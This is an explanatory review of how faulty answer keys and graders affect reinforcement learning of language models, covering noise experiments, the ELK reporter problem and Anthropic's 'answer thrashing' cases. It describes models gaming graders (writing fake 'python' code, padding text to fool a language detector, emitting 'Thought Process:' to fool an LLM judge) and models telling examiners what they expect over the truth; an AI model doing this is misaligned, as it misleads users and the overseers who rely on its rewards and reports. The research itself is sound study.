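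If J is positive, correct answers gain probability. If it is negative, incorrect answers do, and if it is zero, neither gains. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J affect only how fast a model learns, not where it ends up, and in their experiments on programming tasks, the direction of learning changed at zero. Their conclusion about where the model ends up assumes unlimited training. By their own equations, the share of incorrect answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, if the grader makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it makes some. With false negatives, cutting an already small share of incorrect answers to a hundredth of its size therefore takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times, so a developer with a fixed budget may never reach that end point.

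The derivation's first assumption fails when the key's errors depend on the content of the answer. In the group of eight, the narrow key rejects four of the seven true answers and accepts no false ones, so the false negative rate is 57% and J is 0.43. The formula then gives each true answer an advantage of +0.11. This is the correct average over the seven, but Switzerland actually gets +1.29 and the other two countries get −0.77. J is positive and the share of true answers does rise, from 87.5% to over 99% in the table of repeated updates, but two of the three distinct true answers disappear.

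Egashira and colleagues observed that the rates of systematic errors change during training, so J isn't constant here either. With the narrow key, the false negative rate falls from 57% to below 2% in ten updates, and J rises to 0.98.

An average over a whole dataset can hide questions on which training rewards the wrong answer. If 5% of the keys list only a popular falsehood and the rest are complete and correct, J is still high, at about 0.9. But on a border question whose key lists only "Austria", which is false, the eight attempts give Austria an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven true answers −0.38. J for that question is −1, and training on it makes the false answer more likely and the true ones less likely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studied weak software tests, warns against averages for a similar reason: close to half of the reward that the tests gave by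 mistake went to real bugs, mostly on tasks that someone could have identified in advance.

### What the people who write keys tend to choose

A dataset may contain thousands of questions like the border question, each with several correct answers and one stored answer. Imagine that the people who write these keys choose Switzerland 60% of the time, Belgium 30% and Luxembourg 10%. A model that hasn't seen a particular question's key could follow any of these policies:

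| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the three true answers at random | 0.33 |
| Copy the writers' proportions (60/30/10) | 0.46 |
| Always say "Switzerland" | 0.60 |
| Recognise one publisher's style (see below) | 0.90 |

Knowing the writers' habits nearly doubles the reward compared with choosing a correct answer at random. Copying those habits earns less than always giving the writers' favourite answer, because the model then sometimes answers "Luxembourg" when the key probably has something else. The last row assumes that all the Belgium keys come from one publisher whose questions have a recognisable style, so a model that detects the style can answer "Belgium" to that publisher's questions and "Switzerland" to everyone else's.

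A model can follow any of the top three policies without having any idea of an examiner. Key-writers probably favour well-known answers, so a model that habitually names the best-known correct answer would earn about as much reward as one that works out what the key-writer had in mind. We could distinguish the two only by measuring what the model believes about its grader.

Every policy in the table gives only true answers. If 70% of the keys on a subject contain a common misconception and 30% contain the truth, stating the misconception earns 0.70 and stating the truth earns 0.30. The reward then favours the false answer because it is more likely to be in the key. On the border question, no key contains "Austria", so that answer earns nothing, however well the model knows the people who wrote the keys.

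A false answer earns the highest expected reward when it is more likely to be in the key than any single true answer, which can happen even if most keys are correct. Suppose 40% of the writers put "Austria", 30% "Switzerland", 20% "Belgium" and 10% "Luxembourg". Then 60% of the keys are correct, but "Austria" earns 0.40 and the best true answer earns only 0.30. If someone added the missing countries only to the correct keys, each true answer would earn 0.60 and "Austria" would still earn 0.40. Omissions divide the reward among the true answers, so fewer wrong keys are enough to make a false answer earn the most, though omissions alone don't reward false answers.

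### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model can also learn to say false things from a key that is complete and correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under 0-or-1 grading "I don't know" is never the best response. It always scores 0, while a guess's average score equals its probability of being right. A random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average and is false 364 times out of 365. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

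The proof uses the same expected reward as the border question. It averages over the test-taker's beliefs about what the grader will accept, which match its beliefs about what is true only if the key is complete and correct. Kalai and colleagues were mainly concerned with benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who compete on such scores end up with models that guess confidently instead of saying "I don't know". RLVR with a 0-or-1 match uses this scoring rule as the training reward, so the argument applies even more directly.

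One proposed remedy for benchmarks is to tell the model a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being marked right, its expected score is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. Some national examinations have used similar penalties for years.

With an incomplete key, the penalty can discourage correct answers. At a threshold of 75%, an answer marked wrong loses 3 points. On a border question where the key has a 60% chance of containing "Switzerland", the expected score for giving that answer is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that knows three correct answers would do best to deny knowing any. So the penalty teaches honesty about uncertainty only if the grading is almost always correct. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their definition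 of an error, which doesn't cover questions that depend on unstated context, such as whether someone who asks about phones means mobile phones or landlines.

### Reporting what it knows or predicting what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, describes in more general terms the choice between giving the true answer and giving the one the examiner would accept. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show if the system takes certain actions. A second part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is going on, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence.

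Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the same video and gives that as its answer. They agree on every scene that people understand, but disagree if a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it. The translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator would answer that it is safe, because a person watching the screen would think so.

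If every training label is correct, both reporters get the same score, so training doesn't favor either one, as the Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues add that any arbitrariness in the human answers also helps the simulator. This matters more for incomplete keys, because writing down "Switzerland" when "Belgium" would have done as well is arbitrary but not a mistake.

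Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 80 have one correct answer, which is in the key, and 5 have a false reference answer. The other 15 are like the border question: each has three correct answers, and the key stores only one of them, in the same 60/30/10 proportions. A model that always answers correctly, choosing at random when several answers are correct, scores 80 + 5 + 0 = 85 points on average. If it instead always gives the correct answer that writers choose most often, it averages 80 + 9 + 0 = 89. A model that perfectly predicts each writer's answer scores 100, so reward alone favours predicting the writers. Of the 15 points separating this model from the one that chooses at random, 10 come from questions whose stored answer is true. But the skill that earns those 10 points would also reproduce the writers' errors on the 5 questions with false reference answers, and on new questions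 after training.

Even a small advantage could matter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training needs 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, it can clearly tolerate error rates well below 1 in 10,000. The error rates of real keys such as MuSiQue's are far higher, since arbitrary choices count against honesty here just as mistakes do.

Reward isn't the only thing that decides what a model learns, however. Training methods that favour simple solutions might produce the honest translator, which may be simpler because it only has to connect facts the system already has with human words, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that a system's internal picture of the world could become so large and strange that translating it is harder than imitating a person, whose reasoning stays the same size. They are more hopeful about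 favouring speed, because the translator can look up what the system has already worked out, while the simulator has to work through the scene again as a person would. They found ways the simulator might overcome this disadvantage too, but couldn't rule out a training set on which the translator has a lasting advantage.

Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator can earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

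The centre rejects a training strategy as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so these counterexamples show that training might favour the simulator, not that it usually will. On the border question, honesty does look easier, since a model that knows the map can just use it. But language models start with a lot of practice at predicting what people write, so a simulator might have little new to learn. To earn 0.60 instead of 0.33, a model only has to know which answer people usually think of first.

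Earlier training gives another reason for optimism. If a model is mostly truthful before reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model will help keep it truthful. In the earlier example, where 70% of the keys on a subject contain a misconception, a model that can't tell which keys those are might start out stating the truth 95% of the time and the misconception 5% of the time. The formula with exp(reward/β) then leaves the truth at 72% when β is 0.2, but only 26% when β is 0.1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on β, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

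It also depends on how truthful the model was to begin with. Models first learn from large collections of human text, and Kalai and colleagues note that they can pick up the errors in it. The people who write keys have read much of the same material, so a misconception that is common in keys is likely to be common in the starting model too. If the model starts out evenly split between the truth and the misconception, training with a penalty of β = 0.2 leaves it giving the true answer 12% of the time.

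## Reading the results of training with a faulty grader

Researchers have trained many models with graders they knew to be faulty, and the titles of their papers conflict. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) titled their paper *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, a month after Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi think most of these conflicts disappear if you sort the studies by kind of error. They are largely right, but the results also depend on how long training lasted, which model the researchers started from and what they counted as success.

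### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they swapped the rewards so that correct attempts scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. Without swaps, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of the problems swapped, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, the reward no longer carried any information, and training failed.

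Their second experiment makes this less surprising. They ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model began reasoning for so long that it ran out of space before answering. A reward that did not depend on the answer thus produced about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the rise from 5% therefore came from getting the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and a very inaccurate grader is good enough for that. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, collapsed when 30% of the problems had swapped rewards.

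The swaps also differ from the gaps in a real key. In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot, the model saw at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so it rarely if ever saw the same one twice. It therefore had little or no chance to learn that a wrong answer earned reward on a particular problem, as it can when a key omits the same answer on every pass.

Rad and colleagues tested random errors on Python programming, with 10,239 training problems and a smaller Qwen model that solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. They flipped the verdict on each attempt independently and trained for two passes through the data, five times for each pair of error rates:

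| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model still improved when the grader rejected 70% of its correct programs. Accepting 70% of the wrong programs did more harm, although J is 0.3 in both cases. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the result they cite is about the end of training and predicts the opposite. According to that result, errors should eventually disappear faster when there are no false negatives, as in the second case.

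Another of their formulas explains it better. The gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the grader with only false negatives has an average reward of 0.04 and a gap of 1.56. The grader with only false positives has an average reward of 0.74 and a gap of 0.68. When most attempts fail, the first grader rarely gives rewards but gives them only to correct programs, while the second gives most of its rewards to wrong ones.

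*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found more damage. By Gupta and Joshi's account, uncorrected errors lowered final accuracy and harmed abilities outside the training task. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Egashira and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues could recover the lost performance with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate. One would expect this if random errors mainly weaken each update.

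These three groups disagree partly because some of Cai and colleagues' false negatives depended on the format of the answer, so they were systematic, and partly because the groups mean different things by success. Rad and colleagues claim that with unlimited training, random errors affect only the speed of learning, but they say their two passes can't confirm this. Their table shows models that were still behind when training stopped. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, letting small Qwen models make more attempts at each grade-school mathematics problem didn't close such a gap. More attempts per problem aren't the same as more training steps, so this doesn't refute the theory, but a developer with a fixed budget should expect random errors to reduce accuracy somewhat.

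Results also depend on whether training penalizes the model for drifting away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues trained without this penalty. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, a model trained with it settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. Random errors weaken the pull of the reward, so the model ends up giving more wrong answers however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why models in El Mansouri and colleagues' *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026) lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips. That study used the penalty and a fixed budget, and it left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

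Researchers also disagree about whether to flip whole problems or single attempts. Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they thought that flipping single attempts would only slow training down. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered their best reward by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The two studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so it remains unclear which kind of flip does more harm in general.

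### Systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues (May 2026) studied errors that a model can learn to avoid or trigger. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program always knows the right answer. They could therefore damage the grader in a chosen way and still count how many answers were really correct. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each sum and never repeating a sum. Both models started at about 20% correct. After training, they scored as follows on new sums:

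| What the grader did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a certain formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that did not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
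| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With systematic false negatives, the models first dropped the rejected format and then learned the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay. That description fits Qwen well, but OLMo finished 9 points lower when the grader required the bracket, and 13 points lower when it rejected half of the correct answers at random. OLMo might have caught up with more training. Xu and colleagues gained almost 3 points by recovering rejected answers, which also suggests that false negatives can lower the final score in practice.

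Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the grader accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, the models learned to get close. By about step 50 nearly every attempt earned the reward, which left almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. When the grader rewarded the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it rewarded "python", they wrote a small program they couldn't run and made up its result, and accuracy collapsed.

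To learn why some runs plateau and others collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured whether attempts containing a trigger were better or worse than average before training. They then trained one model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. A common trigger that went with good answers led to a plateau. For example, rewarding "to the result", which the model used while adding up, left true accuracy at 68%. A common trigger that went with bad answers led to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. When a trigger was rarer and went with bad answers, the model never learned to exploit it. With "let me verify", for example, accuracy reached 89%.

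A grader's error rate at the start of training would have predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The grader then made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, probably because training pushed them steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

Models don't exploit every false positive in a real grader. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi compared training on a set of Python problems with the original tests and with repaired tests, keeping everything else the same. The leaky original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and the problem didn't grow over 800 steps. But when Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94%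 of the trained model's outputs became the two words "Thought Process:".

### The model that switched to Chinese

In their most extreme test of false negatives, Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo kept answering in English but padded its answers with repeated words until the language detector misidentified the language.

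These results are fairly reassuring about whether models keep giving correct answers. Even a grader that rejected nearly everything at the start didn't make the models worse at sums, because they could still earn the reward with a correct answer. Likewise, when the key for the border question lists only "Switzerland", a model can still earn the reward by giving that correct answer. If the grader rejected every correct answer to a whole class of questions, the model would get no useful signal from them, and Egashira and colleagues expect a plateau at best.

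The experiment can't show whether alternative answers disappear, because each sum has only one right answer. A correct total in Chinese counted as a full success, though a user who reads only English would see a serious loss. If the researchers had instead trained on geography, with a grader that rejected "Belgium" and a test that checked only whether each answer was true, the model could have stopped saying "Belgium" altogether and the results would have shown at most a delay.

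### Keys made of wrong answers

A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error, because the grader rejects correct answers and accepts a wrong one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only when the model can produce a matching answer. The false positive therefore matters most when the wrong answer in the key is one the model already tends to give.

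Zhu and Kang tested keys full of such mistakes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had collected supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported that training the same model on them came within 5% of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers and found that 16.4% of the full set were right. For 9.0% of the problems, the original key had listed only some of the valid answers. The incomplete key had therefore made training look more robust to wrong answers than it was.

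Zhu and Kang removed the problems whose listed answers were correct, which left 12,769, and trained the model again. With only wrong answers in the key, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with a clean key, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. They also mixed wrong answers into a clean key in different proportions, and the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. When half were wrong, five modified training methods, including Cai and colleagues' correction, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with a clean key.

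The model trained on wrong answers beat the starting model on its first attempt, but scored as much as 6.1 points lower when given more attempts. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on the hardest competition problems, compared with 1,343 after training with a clean key. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going well. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the clean one, because the wrong key consisted of answers the model already tended to give.

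Gupta and Joshi classify these wrong keys as errors that the model can't exploit. That seems too generous. Although the model had no single trick to discover, such as writing "python", by repeating its own mistakes it collected far more reward than it would have from a clean key.

Keys full of random whole numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. A model should rarely match a random number, and a group of attempts with no match provides no training signal, so the damage plausibly comes from the rare matches. Zhu and Kang used 16 attempts per problem, which gives a single lucky match an advantage of +3.87, and training strongly reinforces whatever the model wrote on that attempt.

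People and models make different mistakes, so Zhu and Kang also used a real dataset of database queries that people had written to answer questions. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples (62%) and trained five larger models on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. That is a large effect, but this dataset also has far more errors than most answer keys.

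These scores don't show whether the models learned to repeat the false answers in the key, because the test questions were different from the training questions. A model could lose 9 points by reasoning less carefully, without learning any of the false answers.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Similar rewards had almost no effect in Rad and colleagues' experiments and made training fail in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

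One of several proposed explanations, from Shao and colleagues, is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, a word with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72% but can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. A word with a probability of 2% can reach both. Random updates therefore tend to favour words that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which works well for it on mathematics, so strengthening that tendency would raise its score.

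*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama could do so for 3.8%. On a new test that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the change to particular layers, which it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so some of these may be real improvements.

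*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. Its experiments used training data that Qwen had probably not seen, and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The paper calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal, and finds that clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. On this view, random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the question is still open.

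Whichever explanation is right, a higher test score after training is weak evidence that the answer key was good. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating the run with random rewards, and again with rewards for format alone, to see how much of the gain remains. They also recommend using more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and contamination could affect those that relied on the older mathematics tests.

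### Do models lose correct answers?

Rad and colleagues predict a loss of variety. They also cite earlier experiments in which training raised first-attempt success but could reduce the number of problems solved within many attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case, in which training rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Across three models, 21.6% of the problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became solvable, while first-attempt success stayed level or rose.

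Such comparisons depend on how the researchers sample answers. The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. With 16 attempts per sum, the untrained Qwen model of Egashira and colleagues solved 86.2% at a temperature of 1 and 93.8% at 0.6. After training with a perfect grader, it solved 91.0%, so training widened the range of sums it could solve compared with the first figure but narrowed it compared with the second. OLMo solved more after training than it had at either temperature before training.

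All of these problems have one right answer, and success over many attempts shows whether the model can still find it. Someone with an incomplete key also needs to know whether the model still gives the other correct answers. On the border question, a model that always says "Switzerland" succeeds on every attempt without ever giving another correct answer.

### What to watch during training

A developer can follow the average reward, the share of answers that are actually true, success over several attempts, and the number of different true answers. To see how these behave, take the model from the previous section, before and after the same ten GRPO updates, with three different keys:

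| | Average reward | True answers | At least one true answer in eight attempts | Different true answers in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | depends on the key | 87.5% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Key lists all three countries | 98.9% | 98.9% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Key lists only Switzerland | 97.9% | 99.4% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Key lists only Austria | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29% | 0.3 |

The reward ends up above 95% with every key, so readers can't use it to tell a good key from a bad one. Measuring the share of true answers reveals the false key immediately, as long as the judge doesn't use the same key. Held-out training data scored with the faulty key would not help, because that score would rise along with the reward.

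Only the last column reveals the narrow key; the share of true answers and success over eight attempts do not. To compute that column, a developer needs questions for which people have compiled a complete list of correct answers, and should keep those questions out of training. The model answers each one the same number of times before and after training, at the same temperature. Ideally, the questions resemble the training questions, since a model may lose variety on one subject and keep it on another.

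Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a model's words are. Entropy counts differences in wording as well as substance, so a model that alternates between "Switzerland" and "the Swiss Confederation" can look varied by this measure while giving the same answer every time. Entropy does sometimes fall when training goes wrong, as it did by 9% on Zhu and Kang's wrong keys compared with clean ones.

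## Testing what a model says when the key is wrong

Zhu and Kang's accuracy scores do not show whether their models learned the false answers in the key. A more direct test is to ask the trained model again the training questions whose answers in the key an audit found to be false, and compare its answers with those it gives to altered versions of those questions.

### Designing the test

Audits have found plenty of wrong reference answers to use in this test. For each question, the tester needs the false answer from the key, the true answer from experts, and a record showing that the model trained on the question. The tester asks each question several times both before and after training, because a model that already made the mistake didn't learn it from the key. A second copy of the model, trained on the corrected key, shows what the model would have answered without the error.

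Suppose a model was trained on the rolling-circle question from the 1982 SAT, with 3 stored as the answer instead of 4. The tester should ask the question without the original answer choices, because they omit 4 and the model would have to choose a wrong answer whatever it had learned.

If the model answers 3, it may have memorised that number for that question. It may instead work out that the answer is 4 but give the answer that the question's author probably stored. Or it may have adopted the author's false rule, that the number of turns is just one circumference divided by the other. All three produce the same answer here, so the tester has to change the question:

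| Question | True answer | Model memorised "3" | Model predicts the author's mistake | Model adopted the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same exam question, with B's radius five times A's | 6 | 6, or still 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An engineer asks how often a wheel turns while rolling around a fixed wheel five times its size | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| The exam question about the two pyramids, whose author overlooked that some faces line up | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

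The second question detects memorisation, and the engineer's question distinguishes a model that is predicting the author's answer from one that has adopted the false rule. The pyramid question tests how general the prediction is. A model that answers 7 without having trained on it has learned something about examiners that applies well beyond circles. Both exam questions are famous, so a real test would need new ones with similar mistakes.

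Changing a problem's numbers exposes memorised answers better than changing its wording. In a case study in *LogitTrace* (2025), a model answered a problem correctly, gave the same answer when the researchers rephrased it, and gave that answer again, with a full explanation, when they cut the problem down to a few keywords. A reworded question can therefore still trigger a memorised answer. With new numbers, a memorised answer is easy to recognise because it matches neither the new correct answer nor the usual mistake.

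The model's written reasoning also helps show whether it has adopted the false rule. If the model works out four turns and then answers 3, it hasn't. Reasoning that leads to 3 is weaker evidence that it has, because GRPO reinforced the derivation along with the answer. The model may have learned to write that derivation for this question and still handle the engineer's wheel correctly.

### The model that computed 24 and answered 48

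Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a real example while training Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it described the case in the model's system card, a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. One training problem asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the label was wrong and training gave a higher reward for 48.

In the transcript, the model repeatedly calculates 24, writes 48, flags the error and then writes 48 again. It writes that a demon must have possessed it. In its final explanation, the model correctly derives an area of 24, but on the next line it gives 48 as the boxed answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with incorrect labels.

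A false rule about triangles would not explain why the model keeps arriving at 24. The remaining explanations are memorisation and predicting the examiner, and evidence from inside the model favours memorisation. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, and found that a feature that promotes saying "48" contributed to the "48" in the answer. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, its description was "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

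The model seems to have linked this particular problem to a particular number before doing any working. Predicting the author's mistake would normally involve some explanation of how an author might get from 24 to 48, but the published excerpts contain none. They don't mention a key or a grader, and they treat 48 as a typing error. Anthropic also concludes that the model had memorised an incorrect answer.

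This is good evidence about one problem, but the same model could still be predicting examiners on others. The oracle's phrase "the standard answer" could also mean either the official answer or the usual one. The obvious next check is to change the triangle's dimensions. If the model then gave the right area, or still gave 48, that would support memorisation. If it gave twice the right area, it would have learned something more general from the label.

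The written reasoning may also be unreliable, because a model that earns reward for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error let the reward function see about 8% of the reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6. Such training would be more likely to hide a conflict between 24 and 48 than to create one, though, and the attribution graph doesn't rely on the model's own account.

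### How often answer thrashing happens

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts. That is about 70% less often than in training Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for that model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the answer it had been trying to give, but sometimes gave up and returned something empty.

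Anthropic also revised its explanation, because incorrect labels weren't always the cause. The model sometimes thrashed over variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the finding, describes a case where the model tried to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A memorised sequence of words seems to be enough to cause thrashing. This makes it less likely that thrashing has much to do with examiners, and it means a developer who sees thrashing can't assume that the key is wrong.

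Models might often learn false answers even though the rate of thrashing is low. If 5% of training questions had a wrong key, 0.01% of all transcripts would equal one in 500 attempts at those questions. In the other 499, the model might have given the true answer, or it might have given the false one without thrashing. Counting thrashing therefore misses cases where a model has learned to say 48 smoothly, which are the ones where a wrong key has had the most effect.

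A similar pattern can occur when the key is correct. Anthropic observed that on one SWE-bench problem, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own fix, then seemed to recall the reference solution and reproduce its helper functions exactly. A developer who saw only the final code would not have known that the model could solve the problem on its own.

A model can also go back and forth because the question is unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 quotes an attempt at a probability problem in which the model changed its mind 30 times between two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It noted in favour of 2/5 that this answer used more of the information in the problem, and it looked for a simple reading that the author might have intended. It had not already recognised either answer as false. The share of training transcripts with at least ten such reversals never exceeded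 4% for Opus 5, but exceeded 10% early in the training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate of thrashing in Mythos Preview, so most reversals presumably have nothing to do with memorised wrong answers.

### Computing the truth and giving the label

Experiments on small models show how a model can memorise a wrong answer and still be able to work out the right one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer was a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit, so ordinary addition couldn't produce it.

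The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 they gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen the true answers. At about step 5,000 they began to give the false labels instead. By the end of training they reproduced almost all the false labels and still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then checked which digit the model favoured at each layer. On mislabelled sums, the second-to-last layer favoured the true first digit about half the time and the false one about a tenth of the time. The last layer favoured the false digit nearly every time. In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" When they erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity, the model also became worse at producing memorised false answers, although it didn't need that information to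 recall them.

This resembles the triangle case, in which the model computed the correct answer and a memorised one then replaced it. But these small models wrote out no reasoning, so their answers showed no sign of a conflict. A larger model that answers 48 without expressing doubt may also have computed 24 internally. To find out, a tester needs the altered questions or measurements inside the model.

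The experiment couldn't have found a model that predicts the examiner's answers, because random errors can't be predicted. The models also learned by imitating the labels directly, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a false answer only if the model produces it. A model that can add would almost never produce a random wrong sum. Opus 4.6 had presumably answered 48 on its own at some point, perhaps through an ordinary mistake, before the reward made that answer more likely.

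### How far a strong model copies a weak supervisor

People who write real answer keys misjudge hard questions more often than easy ones, and they share misconceptions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this kind of patterned error by training a small language model on a task, having it label new examples, and training a much larger model on those labels. The small model's mistakes came from its limited ability, so they depended on the question.

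To measure the result, they calculated the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every label, including the mistakes, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues connect that failure to the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, a model that answers as its human trainers would.

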